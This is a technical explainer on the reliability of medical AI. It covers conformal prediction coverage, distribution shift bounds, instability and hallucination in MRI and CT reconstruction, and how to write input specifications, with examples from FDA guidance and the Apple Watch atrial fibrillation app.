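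The 19% is close to what theory predicts. With ten cases and a target of 90%, the threshold is the largest of the ten scores. Coverage falls below 85% if all ten scores come from the lowest 85% of possible scores, which has a probability of 0.85¹⁰, or about 20%. For larger sets, the coverage after one calibration follows a beta distribution, and *Inductive Conformal Prediction for Guaranteed Class-Label Coverage in Object Detection* gives the formula. With 499 cases, coverage will be between about 87% and 92.5% in 95% of calibrations.

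### Coverage is an average over patients

Coverage of 90% is an average across patients, so the chance that a particular patient's set is right can be lower. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) gives the example of a skin clinic where 95% of patients are white and 5% are black. Coverage of 92% for white patients and 62% for black patients would still meet a 90% target.

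Coverage can also differ between outcomes. *Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift* (You, Ou and colleagues, 2026) predicted deaths in intensive care using records from 82 hospitals. For one model, 89.5% of the prediction sets contained the true outcome, close to the 90% target. But among patients who died, only 16.1% of the sets contained death. Fewer than 11% of patients died, so a program that predicted survival for everyone would have had about the same overall coverage.

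Overall coverage didn't show how many deaths the sets would miss. Coverage of deaths fell to 2.4% when the researchers divided the model's predicted odds of death by four and recalibrated, and rose to 59.3% when they multiplied the odds by four. Overall coverage stayed between 89.4% and 89.6%, and the AUC didn't change.

Developers can calibrate each group separately, which researchers call Mondrian calibration. The guarantee then holds within each group if its patients are exchangeable. When You and colleagues calibrated separately by outcome and predicted risk, coverage of deaths rose to 90.8%, but 63.7% of patients got a set containing both survival and death, which gives a doctor no information. Each group also needs its own calibration cases, so a hospital that wants 499 cases in each of ten groups needs 4,990. *Stochastic Grouping Conformal Prediction for Effective Subgroup Reliability*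 (2026) proposes a method that doesn't require the sensitive groups to be known in advance. It also notes that several earlier methods improved coverage for such groups mainly by making the sets much larger.

Averaging over hospitals can also hide failures. If coverage is 95% at one hospital and 85% at another of the same size, the pooled coverage is 90%. You et al. also tried calibrating separately for patients with and without a particular measurement on record. This improved pooled coverage in those groups by a median of 1.9 percentage points, but most of the gain disappeared when they examined each hospital in the larger dataset separately. A study at several hospitals should therefore report coverage for each one.

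### Tests on patients

Olsson, Kartasalo and colleagues (2022) ran an early large test in medicine, reported in *Estimating diagnostic uncertainty in artificial intelligence assisted pathology using conformal prediction*. They added conformal prediction to an algorithm that detects prostate cancer in biopsies, calibrated benign and cancerous biopsies separately, and set the target at 99.9%. On 794 new biopsies from the same laboratory and scanners, the algorithm alone made 14 errors. With conformal prediction it made one, and 175 biopsies (22%) got both labels and would have gone to a pathologist.

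One error in 794 doesn't establish an error rate of 0.1%, because it is compatible with a true rate of up to 0.7%. The standard rule also needs 999 calibration cases in each class for a target of 99.9%, and the calibration set had only 471 benign biopsies and 366 with cancer. With these numbers, the lowest error rates that the rule can guarantee are 1/472 and 1/367, or about 0.2% and 0.3%. The 837 calibration biopsies were also not independent, because they came from only 123 men.

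Olsson and colleagues also tested the algorithm on 179 biopsies with rare kinds of tissue. Errors fell from 44 to three, but 80% of the biopsies would have needed a pathologist. When they trained the algorithm on images from one scanner and tested it on images from another, errors exceeded the permitted rate. A statistical test could detect the change of scanner with 49 slides, and a change of both scanner and laboratory with ten to twelve.

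Later studies have confirmed that the method works when patients come from the same source. *Conformal prediction enables disease course prediction and allows individualized diagnostic uncertainty* (2025) calibrated a model for diagnosing multiple sclerosis on 5,771 hospital visits by 720 patients, and the observed error rates closely matched the chosen ones. *Understanding uncertainty in large language model predictions of early death* (2026) studied a GPT model that predicts early death from intensive-care notes. Coverage exceeded the 90% target overall but was too low for patients who survived.

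Doctors may still find the sets unhelpful. *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification* compared the sets with labels from several experts for the same images of cervical cells. The sets reliably contained the true class but often also included classes that the experts considered unlikely. A pathologist might then spend time ruling out those unlikely diagnoses.

### When one case in ten comes from elsewhere

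All these guarantees assume an unchanged population. Suppose an algorithm's true accuracy was 95%, and one case in ten now comes from a clinic whose images nobody has tested. The other nine come from the same population as before. The algorithm might get every image from the new clinic wrong, so the only guaranteed accuracy is

0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 0% = 85.5%

It could also get all of them right, which would give 95.5%. In practice, nobody knows the true accuracy. If a test found 900 correct answers out of 1,000, the lower end of the interval is 88%, and the guarantee falls to 0.9 × 88%, or about 79%. A larger test at the original hospital would narrow the interval but would provide no information about the new clinic.

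Often the whole population changes, and there is no part that stayed the same. Mathematicians measure such a change by the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities of any one event in the two populations. It is 0 if the populations are identical and 1 if they have nothing in common. "The algorithm answers correctly" is itself an event, so

accuracy in the new population ≥ accuracy in the old population − total variation distance

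For populations divided into categories, the distance is half the sum of the absolute differences in each category's share. Suppose a hospital takes 60% of its X-rays on scanner A, 30% on scanner B and 10% on a portable machine, and the shares change to 40%, 30% and 30%. The distance is (20 + 0 + 20)/2, or 20 percentage points. If nothing else changes, an accuracy of 95% can fall to 75% at worst. The bound also applies to conformal prediction, where a coverage of 90% can fall to 70% at worst.

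The example is easy only because it considers just the scanner. The true distance is measured over complete images and their labels, and a harmless difference can make it very large. In the pneumonia study by Zech and colleagues, a network could tell NIH's images from Mount Sinai's almost without error. The probability that the network attributes an image to Mount Sinai therefore differs by more than 0.99 between the two hospitals, which puts the distance above 0.99 too. The bound then allows the accuracy to fall from 95% to zero, even if the only difference between the hospitals' images is a metal token that the diagnostic algorithm ignores.

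Conversely, a fall in coverage gives a minimum distance between two populations. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) tested models for kidney disease on a different population. Coverage fell from 97% to as low as 22%, so the distance was at least 0.75, ignoring chance variation. One of the models still gave a single answer for every patient, which a doctor could take as a sign of certainty, but about three quarters of those answers were wrong.

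### A finer bound that is hard to use

Ben-David and colleagues published a bound in 2010, in *A theory of learning from different domains*, that ignores differences no classifier of the chosen type could respond to. For any classifier in a family, such as all networks of one design,

error in the new population ≤ error in the old population + D + λ

Two classifiers from the family may disagree more often in one population than in the other. D is the largest such difference for any pair. λ is the smallest sum of errors on the old and new populations that any single classifier in the family could achieve.

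Suppose the error at the old hospital is 5%. The pair of classifiers whose disagreement changes most between the hospitals disagrees on 10% of the old cases and 25% of the new ones, so D is 15 points. The best single classifier has an error of 2% at the old hospital and 3% at the new one, which add up to a λ of 5 points. The error at the new hospital is then at most 5 + 15 + 5 = 25%.

A hospital can rarely measure these terms. Estimating λ takes labelled cases from the new hospital, and a hospital with enough of those could test the algorithm directly. Leaving λ out isn't safe, because it is the term that grows when the two hospitals define a disease differently. Estimating D needs no labels, but it requires searching all pairs of classifiers in the family. If the family is flexible enough to tell which hospital an image came from, it may contain two networks that agree on every image from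 the old hospital and disagree on every image from the new one, in which case D is 1 and the bound is useless again.

Simpler measures of shift are also poor predictors of how much performance will fall. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) examined eight supply-chain prediction tasks that went through the same shift at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. Coverage fell by less than one percentage point in some and by more than 70 in others. Standard measures detected a shift in all eight tasks but had almost no correlation with the size of the fall. This fits the theory, since a distance only sets an upper limit on how much performance can fall.

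### Weighting the calibration cases

If developers know how the population has changed, they can sometimes restore the guarantee. Tibshirani and colleagues proposed weighted conformal prediction in 2019 for covariate shift, in which only the mix of inputs changes. Each calibration case gets the weight

w(x) = probability of input x in the new population / probability of x in the old population

and the threshold becomes the score below which 90% of the total weight lies, instead of 90% of the cases. The new patient's own weight also counts, as if it belonged to the highest score, which makes the threshold slightly more cautious.

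Suppose 80% of the patients at the old hospital are under 70, compared with 50% at the new one, and age is the only thing that differs. Younger patients get a weight of 0.5/0.8, or 0.625, and older ones 0.5/0.2, or 2.5. The figures below are again invented:

| Threshold | Younger patients above it | Older patients above it | Coverage, old hospital | Coverage, new hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 5% | 30% | 90% | 82.5% |
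| 0.75 | 3% | 17% | 94.2% | 90% |

Ordinary calibration at the old hospital would set the threshold at 0.60, and coverage at the new hospital would be too low. Weighting raises the threshold to about 0.75, but it also makes the calibration less precise because a few older patients now carry much of the weight. By a common rule of thumb, 500 weighted cases with these ages give only about as much precision as 320 unweighted ones.

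The correction fails under concept shift, for example if the new hospital defines the disease differently. It also fails for kinds of patients absent from the calibration set. If only the frequency of the disease has changed, the weights have to be based on the labels instead of the inputs. Unlabelled images alone can't show which kind of shift has occurred.

Even under pure covariate shift, developers have to estimate the weights. For images, they can train a network to tell the two hospitals apart and convert its probabilities into weights. If the network separates them almost perfectly, as one did with the pneumonia X-rays, nearly all calibration cases get a weight close to zero and a few get very large ones.

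Weighting didn't help in *A Generalizable and Interpretable Framework for Molecular Subtype Classification*, a 2026 study that classified subtypes of pancreatic cancer. Coverage on patients from another collection was 84.7% with or without weights, below the 95% target. The weights evidently didn't correct for whatever had changed between the collections.

A hospital that can label some of its own cases doesn't need to estimate weights. *High performance white blood cell classification using ensemble CNNs* recalibrated a model on 1,000 images from an outside collection and tested it on another 1,000 from the same collection. Coverage was 90.2% for a target of 90% and 94.6% for a target of 95%, and both differences are small enough to be due to chance. The answers became less precise, with 6.4% of the sets at the 95% target containing more than one cell type, compared with none on the original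 data.

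## Limits set by the measurement itself

Recalibrating or retraining an algorithm can't recover detail that the device never recorded. If two patients produce identical readings, no algorithm can use those readings to tell them apart. In *Hallucinations in medical devices* (2025), Granstedt, Kc and colleagues at the FDA call this a fundamental limitation of imaging systems. They argue that later processing can make an image easier to read but can't add information about the patient.

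### Sampling and slice thickness

A device that takes f readings a second can't distinguish frequencies above f/2 from lower ones. Suppose an ECG device takes 250 readings a second, and compare a wave of 50 cycles a second with one of 200. Both start at their peak. By the next reading, the slow wave has completed 0.2 of a cycle and the fast one 0.8. A wave has the same height 0.2 of a cycle after a peak as 0.2 of a cycle before the next, so both readings are 0.31 times the peak. The same happens at every later reading n, because

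cos(2π × 200n/250) = cos(2πn − 2π × 50n/250) = cos(2π × 50n/250).

Manufacturers filter out high frequencies before sampling because they would otherwise appear as false slow waves. The fast detail is lost with or without this filter. For example, a pacemaker's pulse may last only half a millisecond, while the readings are four milliseconds apart.

A CT scanner averages over space in a similar way. If a lesion is 1 mm thick and 40 units brighter than its surroundings on the CT scale, a 5 mm slice shows it as only 8 units brighter. A lesion that fills the whole slice but is only 8 units brighter gives the same value. Slices of 1 mm would separate the two, but each receives a fifth of the photons at the same dose, so its relative noise is √5, or 2.2, times as high. If the noise rises from 10 to 22 units, the thin lesion still stands out better, at 1.8 times the noise instead of 0.8. An algorithm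 tested on thin slices can therefore fail on thick ones in ways that retraining cannot fix, so the written conditions of use should include slice thickness.

### Images from incomplete data

In MRI, as in CT, software computes the picture x from the scanner's readings

y = Ax + e,

where the matrix A describes how the scanner turns an image into readings and e is the measurement error. An MRI scanner measures how strongly the image contains wave patterns of different fineness. Each reading takes time, so hospitals often skip some of them to shorten the scan.

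An MRI image of 256 × 256 pixels has 65,536 unknown values. *The troublesome kernel* (Gottschling, Antun and colleagues, 2020) points out that a scan that takes a quarter as many readings supplies only 16,384 equations. That leaves 49,152 independent ways to change the image without changing any reading. This makes the problem ill-posed, the mathematical term for a problem where the data don't determine one answer or where a tiny error in the data can change the answer greatly.

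Changes that are almost invisible to the scanner cause trouble too. Let x and x′ be the images of two patients, and suppose a method Φ gets both right from noise-free readings, so that Φ(Ax) = x and Φ(Ax′) = x′. Now let the first patient's readings contain the error e = Ax′ − Ax. The method receives Ax + e, which equals Ax′, and returns the second patient's image. It has therefore magnified the error by a factor of

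‖x′ − x‖ / ‖Ax′ − Ax‖.

This factor is large when the images differ greatly but their readings barely differ. The argument doesn't require perfect accuracy, because if the method reconstructs each image to within η, its two answers still differ by at least ‖x′ − x‖ − 2η.

In a simple example, a scanner records a two-pixel image but registers the second pixel at a hundredth of its strength, so its measurement matrix is A = diag(1, 0.01). A healthy patient has the image (0, 0) and a patient with a lesion has (0, 1), so their readings are (0, 0) and (0, 0.01). Any method that reconstructs both images correctly must turn a difference of 0.01 between readings into a difference of 1 between images, and so must magnify some errors a hundredfold. A method that always sets the second pixel to 0 avoids this magnification but misses every such lesion. If the second reading has Gaussian noise with a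 standard deviation of 0.01, even the best cutoff, halfway between the two readings, misclassifies 31% of healthy patients and 31% of patients with the lesion.

Gottschling and colleagues demonstrated the effect by adding a small tumour to a brain image in a simulated MRI scan. The tumour had a size of 0.4, measured as length, but changed the readings by only 0.0056, about 72 times less. They trained a network to reconstruct the brain correctly with and without the tumour. Small changes to the readings then caused the network to add a tumour to the healthy brain or remove the real one. A classical method was stable but left the tumour out.

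Ordinary training encourages this behaviour because it rewards a network for reconstructing every training image correctly, including pairs that produce almost the same scanner readings. More training images can add more such pairs. Requiring the reconstruction to match the readings doesn't solve the problem either, because both brains match them almost equally well.

### Experiments on learned reconstruction

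Antun, Renna and colleagues tested six image reconstruction networks in three ways (*On instabilities of deep learning in image reconstruction*, 2019; published in *PNAS* in 2020). They searched for tiny harmful perturbations, much as attackers do with classifiers, added small visible details such as card symbols and the words "CAN U SEE IT", and changed the number of readings after training.

| Network and scan | Tiny perturbations | Added details | More readings |
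|---|---|---|---|
| AUTOMAP, brain MRI | Severe distortion | Preserved | Not possible |
| Deep MRI, heart MRI | Severe distortion | Preserved | Better image |
| MRI-VN, knee MRI | Severe distortion | Somewhat blurred | No improvement |
| DAGAN, brain MRI | Not reported | Badly blurred | Worse image |
| Med 50, CT | Clear distortion | Not reported | Worse image |
| Ell 50, CT | Not reported | Erased | Worse image |

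The last column matters most for daily work because some scanners let the operator choose the share of readings for every scan. A network trained at 25% may produce a worse picture when the operator raises the share to 35%, even though the operator expects a better one.

Ell 50's failure is less surprising than it looks, because its developers trained it only on pictures of ellipses. The comparison with classical methods also has a weakness. Antun and colleagues searched for perturbations that would harm the networks, then tested a classical method on the same perturbations. The classical method performed well, but they didn't search for perturbations that would harm it.

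In *Solving Inverse Problems With Deep Neural Networks*, Genzel, Macdonald and März (2020) compared more than 25 networks with total-variation minimisation, a classical method that looks for an image that fits the readings with as little difference between neighbouring pixels as possible. In every setting, some networks withstood worst-case perturbations at least as well as the classical method. The networks also did better under medium or strong random noise.

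On real knee scans, total-variation minimisation smeared fine detail like an oil painting. The networks kept the image sharp, but under strong perturbations they added tiny vessel-like structures in the fat around the joint. A radiologist can see the smearing and distrust the image, but would see no similar sign that a sharp vessel was false.

In another test, researchers perturbed simulated scans of ellipses, and a network reconstructed ellipses that weren't there. Total-variation minimisation produced the same false ellipses from the same perturbed readings. The perturbation had therefore put them into the data, as we would expect from the two-patient argument.

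A network trained on noise-free readings of handwritten digits broke down when worst-case noise reached about 15% of the signal, but adding random noise to the training data prevented this. The two-pixel scanner helps to explain why. Suppose half the training patients have the lesion and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.01. The answer with the lowest average squared error is 0.38 for a second reading of 0 and 0.62 for a reading of 0.01. Magnification falls from 100 to 24, but both patients now get a grey pixel that doesn't show whether they have the lesion. Gottschling and colleagues had doubted that random noise would cure instability, since a harmful perturbation stays harmful when random noise is added to it. The findings are compatible, because a network trained with noise gives up some of the accuracy that makes the magnification unavoidable.

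Darestani, Chaudhari and Heckel (2021), in *Measuring Robustness in Deep Learning Based Compressive Sensing*, also tailored the perturbations to each method, using ten knee images. Perturbations designed for either a classical method or a standard network badly harmed the method they were designed for and only mildly harmed the other. When the researchers moved between collections of knee scans, or between knees and brains, trained and classical methods lost similar amounts of quality. But they had first adjusted the resolution of the new knee scans by hand for VarNet, the best network. VarNet was particularly sensitive to the change of collection without this adjustment, and a hospital might not know it was needed.

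On 22 knee images with marked injuries or disease, the networks reproduced the small abnormal areas more accurately than the classical method. Darestani and colleagues also describe a case from the fastMRI contest in which every competing network failed to show a torn meniscus, an injury that may need surgery.

The two later studies are the fairer comparison because they attacked each method separately, and they leave little support for the view that networks are always less stable than classical methods. They don't show that either kind is safe, because none of these searches is certain to find the worst perturbation, and total error, which Genzel and colleagues measured, can hide the loss of a small feature. A stable reconstruction also doesn't prevent errors in a program that uses it. When Genzel and colleagues passed reconstructed images of handwritten digits to a classifier, small perturbations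 of the readings made it misread a 9 that people could still recognize, whichever reconstruction method they used.

### Invented and missing detail

Granstedt and colleagues define a hallucination as an error plausible enough to deceive the person or program using the output. In their CT example, a network that sharpened a low-resolution scan added two loops of bowel. The loops looked natural, and only a comparison with the full-resolution scan showed that they were false. By contrast, streaks from a scan with too few angles are easy to recognise and to trace to their cause. *Triggering hallucinations in model-based MRI reconstruction via adversarial perturbations* (2026) gives examples of a false feature being added (an extra groove in a brain) and a real one being removed (a meniscal tear).

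The usual quality scores are poor at detecting such errors. Suppose a method erases a ten-pixel tear from an image of 320 × 320 pixels, making each of those ten pixels wrong by half the brightness range. The root mean squared error is √(10 × 0.25/102,400), or about 0.5% of the range. A method that makes every pixel too bright by 0.5% of the range, which nobody would notice, gets about the same score.

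*A Tutorial on MRI Reconstruction* (2025) notes that tissue features are more likely to vanish or leak into the wrong place when scanners collect fewer readings to save time. *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems* (Iagaru, Gottschling and colleagues, 2026) cites a clinical study of Deep Resolve Boost, an MRI reconstruction program. Image quality was good or fair in 94.5% of cases with accelerated scans, yet 84.8% of the accelerated sequences contained artefacts that the standard scans didn't. The 84.8% counts artefacts of every kind, so it isn't a rate of false diagnoses. It also doesn't isolate the program's effect, because the accelerated scans were both faster and processed differently. In two patients, however, new spots in the temporal lobes could have been mistaken for disease.

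Iagaru and colleagues propose a way to calculate how much detail the readings leave undetermined. They take all realistic images that fit a given set of readings within the noise and compute the largest distance between any two. In the two-pixel example, if the second pixel lies between 0 and 1 and the measurement error is at most 0.01, a second reading of 0.005 fits every possible value of that pixel, so the distance is 1. Any value a method returns will then be wrong by at least 0.5 for either the healthy patient or the one with the lesion.

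The largest such distance over all possible readings also limits the size of any false detail a method can insert, as long as its images are always realistic and always fit the readings. But Iagaru and colleagues prove that broad classes of methods, including very stable ones, can't avoid small false details.

The calculation does not need a correct image of the patient, which is an advantage in a hospital. It does need a description of what counts as realistic, and in most of the experiments that description is a finite collection of images. If the collection has no brain with a particular rare tumour, the calculated distance may be too small, and that error matters for a patient who has the tumour.

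### More readings or fewer possible images

Additional measurements can restore a guarantee. In the two-pixel example, averaging 25 repeated scans lowers the noise from 0.01 to 0.002, and the share of misclassified patients falls from 31% to 0.6%. If the scanner didn't register the second pixel at all, repetition wouldn't help, and the hospital would need a different kind of reading, such as one from a new coil. In the two-pixel example, a coil that registered the second pixel at half its strength would reduce the magnification from 100 to 2.

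The choice of readings can matter as much as their number. In Genzel and colleagues' knee scans, reconstructions from 23% of the readings, taken along parallel lines, seemed more vulnerable than reconstructions from 17%, taken along lines through the centre. This held for both the network and the classical method, although the two sets of images also differed in other ways.

The alternative is to restrict which images can occur. The most studied restriction is sparsity, which means that a few numbers describe the image. Suppose a scanner takes two readings of three positions, y₁ = x₁ + x₂ and y₂ = x₂ + x₃:

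| Bright spots | y₁ | y₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Position 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Position 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Position 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Positions 1 and 3 | 1 | 1 |

If every patient has at most one spot, the readings identify its position and brightness. Noise also causes little trouble, because the readings of two images with one spot each always differ by at least 0.62 times the distance between the images. Telling the images apart therefore requires magnifying differences in the readings by a factor of at most about 1.6. A classical method finds the spot by choosing, from all images that fit the readings, the one with the smallest sum of absolute values. For the readings (1, 1), it chooses the image with a single spot at position 2, which has a sum of 1 instead of 2.

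Medical images rarely consist of a few bright spots, but many have large even areas and few edges. Software can rewrite such an image as wavelet coefficients, which describe detail at different scales, and most of them are close to zero. Gottschling and colleagues give the standard guarantee for this case:

error ≤ C₁r/√s + C₂η

Here s is the number of large coefficients allowed, r is the sum of the absolute values of all the others, and η is a limit on the noise. If, for illustration, both constants are 2, s = 400, r = 2 and η = 0.05, the error is at most 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3, so a lesion of size 0.25 could disappear without violating the guarantee.

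The constants are moderate only if every sparse image x produces scanner measurements Ax that are not too small relative to x. That is, ‖x‖ ≤ γ‖Ax‖ must hold for all sparse images with the same moderate γ. If the tumour in the simulated brain scan counted as sparse, γ would have to be at least 72, so the guarantee would be of little use for such tumours.

Limiting the possible images can also help neural networks. *Deep neural networks can stably solve high-dimensional, noisy, non-linear inverse problems* (2022) examines when this makes reconstruction stable enough for a network with a fixed Lipschitz constant.

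### Can a clinician check the restriction?

The finished image can't show whether the patient met the restriction, even if it looks sharp and fits the readings. For example, a patient with spots at positions 1 and 3 gets an image with one spot at position 2. This image is sparse and fits the readings perfectly, but it is wrong about every position.

A hospital can check the assumption for a group of patients by taking complete scans of some of them, calculating the coefficients and measuring how much remains when the largest s are removed. This check provides little information about a rare disease that none of the scanned patients had. The manufacturer should check the condition on A, but an exact check is usually not feasible for a matrix as large as a scanner's.

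Clinical knowledge can sometimes show that a method is unsuitable for a patient. Miliary tuberculosis, for example, scatters many tiny nodules through the lungs, so a method that assumes the image has little fine detail is a poor choice when a doctor suspects this disease. But the doctor may be ordering the scan because nobody knows yet what is wrong.

For an individual patient, the best check is another measurement. In the example, a third reading that covers only position 1 would expose the mistake, because the scanner would measure 1 where the picture shows 0. In the study of Deep Resolve Boost, other sequences from the same examinations, including high-resolution 3D images, confirmed that the new spots weren't lesions. A radiologist who sees a suspicious spot has a reason to look at other sequences or order a slower scan, but nothing prompts that check when the reconstruction has erased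 a lesion. The hospital therefore has to decide before the scan, from the symptoms and the referral, which patients need the full set of readings.

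## Writing down which inputs are allowed

A hospital can decide which scans suit an algorithm only if it knows which scans the developer tested. That information belongs in the input specification, a written list of the signals, devices, settings and patients for which a hospital may use the algorithm. It is more detailed than an intended use, which describes the algorithm's purpose. For example, a nurse couldn't tell from the intended use "screening adults for heart disease" whether a trace from an old recorder is acceptable.

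### The parts of a specification

FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), a draft guidance for developers, contains a worked example. Its invented program looks for "Disease X", a thickening of the heart wall, in ECGs. The program accepts ten seconds of a 12-lead ECG from any of four recorders, each of which takes 500 readings a second. Other algorithms need other limits:

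| Part | Example of a limit | Test that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Device make and model | Four named ECG recorders | Separate results for each recorder |
| Sampling rate or slice thickness | CT slices of 1 to 2 mm | The same scans at several thicknesses |
| Duration | Ten seconds | Traces cut to shorter lengths |
| Body part and view | Left hand, fingers pointing up | Rotated and flipped images |
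| Age and exclusions | 22 or older, no pacemaker | Separate results for each group |
| Units | Creatinine in mg/dL | Records from laboratories that use other units |
| Missing values | At most two of 12 blood tests | Records with values removed |
| Software versions | Scanner software 4.2 or 4.3 | A repeat of the tests after each update |

Limits have to be exact, and even FDA's example leaves gaps. The program is for patients "above the age of 22", while its validation study excluded patients under 22, so a patient who has just turned 22 is old enough for the study but arguably not for the program. The study also excluded people with pacemakers, but the formal statement of whom the program is for doesn't mention them, so a doctor who reads only that statement could use the program on patients it wasn't tested on.

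### Each limit needs a test result

Developers can find an algorithm's breaking point by altering inputs and then set the limit on the safe side of it. Suppose a developer tests a program that looks for small lung nodules on CT. She requires the lower end of the 95% interval for sensitivity to be at least 85%. The figures are invented:

| Scanner and slice thickness | Nodules found | 95% interval | Status |
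|---|---|---|---|
| A, 1 mm | 372 of 400 | 90% to 95% | Passes |
| A, 2 mm | 360 of 400 | 87% to 93% | Passes |
| A, 3 mm | 320 of 400 | 76% to 84% | Tested and fails |
| B, 1 mm | 18 of 20 | 68% to 99% | Too few cases to tell |
| B, 2 mm | – | – | Never tested |

The specification can therefore allow scanner A with slices of 1 to 2 mm. It is reasonable to include 1.5 mm, which lies between two settings that passed, but not 0.5 mm, because thinner slices are noisier and nobody tested that thickness.

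Besides the allowed settings, the developer should list which settings failed and which ones she never tested, because a hospital should handle these two groups differently. At 3 mm on scanner A, the program is known to miss too many nodules, so the hospital needs thinner slices or a radiologist who reads the scan without the program. The program was never tested on scanner B at 2 mm but may work well there, and a hospital that owns this scanner could collect cases to find out.

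She also has to specify which combinations of scanner and slice thickness are allowed. If scanner B later passes at 1 mm and she adds it to the list of scanners, the specification will read "scanners A and B, slices of 1 to 2 mm". That wording would allow scanner B at 2 mm, which has not been tested.

### A watch that looks for atrial fibrillation

In 2018, FDA authorised an Apple Watch app that checks for atrial fibrillation. The wearer touches the watch's crown for 30 seconds while it records a single-lead ECG. According to FDA's *De Novo Summary (DEN180044)*, which explains the decision, the app reports sinus rhythm (the normal rhythm), atrial fibrillation or an inconclusive result. Results are inconclusive because the signal is poor or because the heart rate or rhythm is outside the app's range.

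Apple widened that range in a second version, which FDA cleared in 2020. FDA's full summary of the 2018 version and Apple's summary of the 2020 version, both of which Innolitics republishes, give these limits:

| Heartbeats per minute | 2018 version | 2020 version |
|---|---|---|
| Under 50 | Inconclusive | Low heart rate, no rhythm result |
| 50 to about 100 | Sinus rhythm or atrial fibrillation | Sinus rhythm or atrial fibrillation |
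| About 100 to 120 | Atrial fibrillation, or inconclusive if regular | Atrial fibrillation, or high heart rate without it |
| 121 to 150 | Inconclusive | Atrial fibrillation, or high heart rate without it |
| Over 150 | Inconclusive | High heart rate, no rhythm result |

The upper limit is 150 beats a minute because the trial of the second version didn't cover faster heart rates. Participants exercised to raise their heart rates, but to no more than 150. According to Innolitics, sensitivity was 98.5% for heart rates from 50 to 150. The app may or may not work at faster heart rates.

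Both versions are for people aged 22 or older. This limit exists because US law counts anyone younger as a paediatric patient and Apple's 2018 application used no clinical data on such patients, not because the heart changes at 22. There may also be little evidence for young adults, since participants in the 2018 study were aged 22 to 92, with a median age of 71.

The 2018 app is also not for people who already have a diagnosis of atrial fibrillation. The likely reason is that they would learn little from a message saying they have the condition. A poor test result can't be the reason, because Apple measured the app's sensitivity on people with a diagnosis. In the group with atrial fibrillation, 93% had a persistent or permanent form of it. FDA describes another Apple Watch feature, which estimates how much of the time a person spends in atrial fibrillation, as intended only for users who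 do have a diagnosis.

Participants in the 2018 study also rested for five minutes and received coaching on posture and grip before recording. People at home may skip the rest and hold the watch badly, so the share of inconclusive results could be higher than in the study.

### Two sensitivities for one watch

Of the 602 participants in the 2018 study, 556 had a result from the app. It rejected 49 of these recordings as unreadable and couldn't classify another 19, so about one in eight was inconclusive. These are the results for the 277 people with atrial fibrillation:

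| App's result | People with atrial fibrillation |
|---|---|
| Atrial fibrillation | 236 |
| Sinus rhythm | 4 |
| Unclassified | 7 |
| Unreadable | 30 |

The reported sensitivity of 98.3% (236/240) leaves out the inconclusive results. With those included, the app gave the correct result to 236 of 277 people with atrial fibrillation, or 85.2%. The first figure is useful to someone who already has a definite result, and the second to someone deciding whether to rely on the app.

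A strict input limit can make an algorithm look better without improving it. In the 2025 draft, FDA compares two hypothetical phone apps that use the same model to detect a skin disease. The app that rejects more photographs as poor appears more accurate, because some of the photographs it rejects are good pictures of difficult cases. FDA recommends reporting the share of rejected cases and recalculating performance as if the algorithm had got all of them wrong. For the watch, this worst-case figure is the same 85.2%.

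The watch rejected 10.8% of recordings from people with atrial fibrillation as unreadable, compared with 6.8% of those from people in sinus rhythm. If this difference is real, the quality check removes sick people more often than healthy ones. But chance would produce a difference at least this large about 10% of the time, and the people with atrial fibrillation were 14 years older on average.

A specification also applies to only one version of the software. In its 2020 application, Apple lists the Apple Watch Series 4, 5 and 6 as compatible with the old version, but only Series 4 and 5 with the new one. At the time of clearance, the new version's wider heart rate range therefore did not apply to the newest watch.

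### A laboratory changes its units

Algorithms that read health records depend on units, which a laboratory can change without telling the algorithm's users. A simple range check would catch some of these changes. For example, a normal level of creatinine, a marker of kidney function, is about 0.9 in milligrams per decilitre but about 80 in micromoles per litre.

A harder case is D-dimer, a protein fragment whose level in the blood rises when the body breaks down a clot. Some laboratories report it in fibrinogen-equivalent units (FEU) and others in D-dimer units (DDU), and the number in DDU is about half the number in FEU for the same sample. Both numbers are plausible, and the unit for either may appear in the record as just "ng/mL".

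Suppose an algorithm flags patients for a lung scan if their D-dimer is above 500 ng/mL FEU. Each month the hospital tests 100 patients with a clot in the lung and 900 without one. The laboratory then buys a new test kit that reports DDU, so a reading of 500 now corresponds to about 1,000 FEU. The figures are invented:

| | Old kit, FEU | New kit, DDU |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with a clot above 500 | 97 of 100 | 70 of 100 |
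| Patients without a clot above 500 | 400 of 900 | 150 of 900 |

The hospital now misses 27 more clots a month. Also, 250 fewer patients without a clot need a scan, a more visible change that the staff may welcome.

The specification should therefore name the test kit and the type of unit, not just "D-dimer in ng/mL". Multiplying the new results by two would correct most of the error, but the factor is approximate because kits differ. Before switching, the laboratory should run both kits on the same blood samples and compare the algorithm's outputs.

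Words can have the same problem as units. In the draft, FDA gives the example of a hospital and a manufacturer that both have a field called "sex", but one records sex at birth and the other records self-reported sex.

The developer also has to state which values may be missing, and FDA asks for an explanation of how a lost input affects performance. If a model reads 12 blood tests and can run with up to two missing, there are 12 ways to lose one value and 66 ways to lose two. A developer can test all 78 by deleting values from complete records. But doctors order fewer tests for patients who seem well, so complete records come mostly from sicker people. The developer should also test the model on records that were already incomplete.

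### What FDA asks for

FDA recommends in the draft that developers list compatible devices and acceptable recording settings and explain how to prepare the input. It also asks for results broken down by recording equipment and hospital, and suggests that at least three US sites in different regions may be appropriate for validation. Depending on the risk, it says, developers should test robustness to "reasonably foreseeable changes in input data and conditions of use". For measuring devices, FDA suggests repeating a measurement on the same patient, first with the same operator and device and then with different ones.

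FDA doesn't specify how much performance loss is acceptable or which changes to test, so developers decide which changes are foreseeable. FDA asks for "reasonable numbers" of cases in each subgroup, but a study needs enough for a statistically reliable result only if the developer makes a specific claim about that subgroup. A developer might therefore list Scanner B as compatible even though the study included only 20 nodules from it.

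None of these recommendations is binding, and the guidance is still a draft. FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* listed it among the second-priority documents to finalise. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that the agency made it a top priority for fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026.

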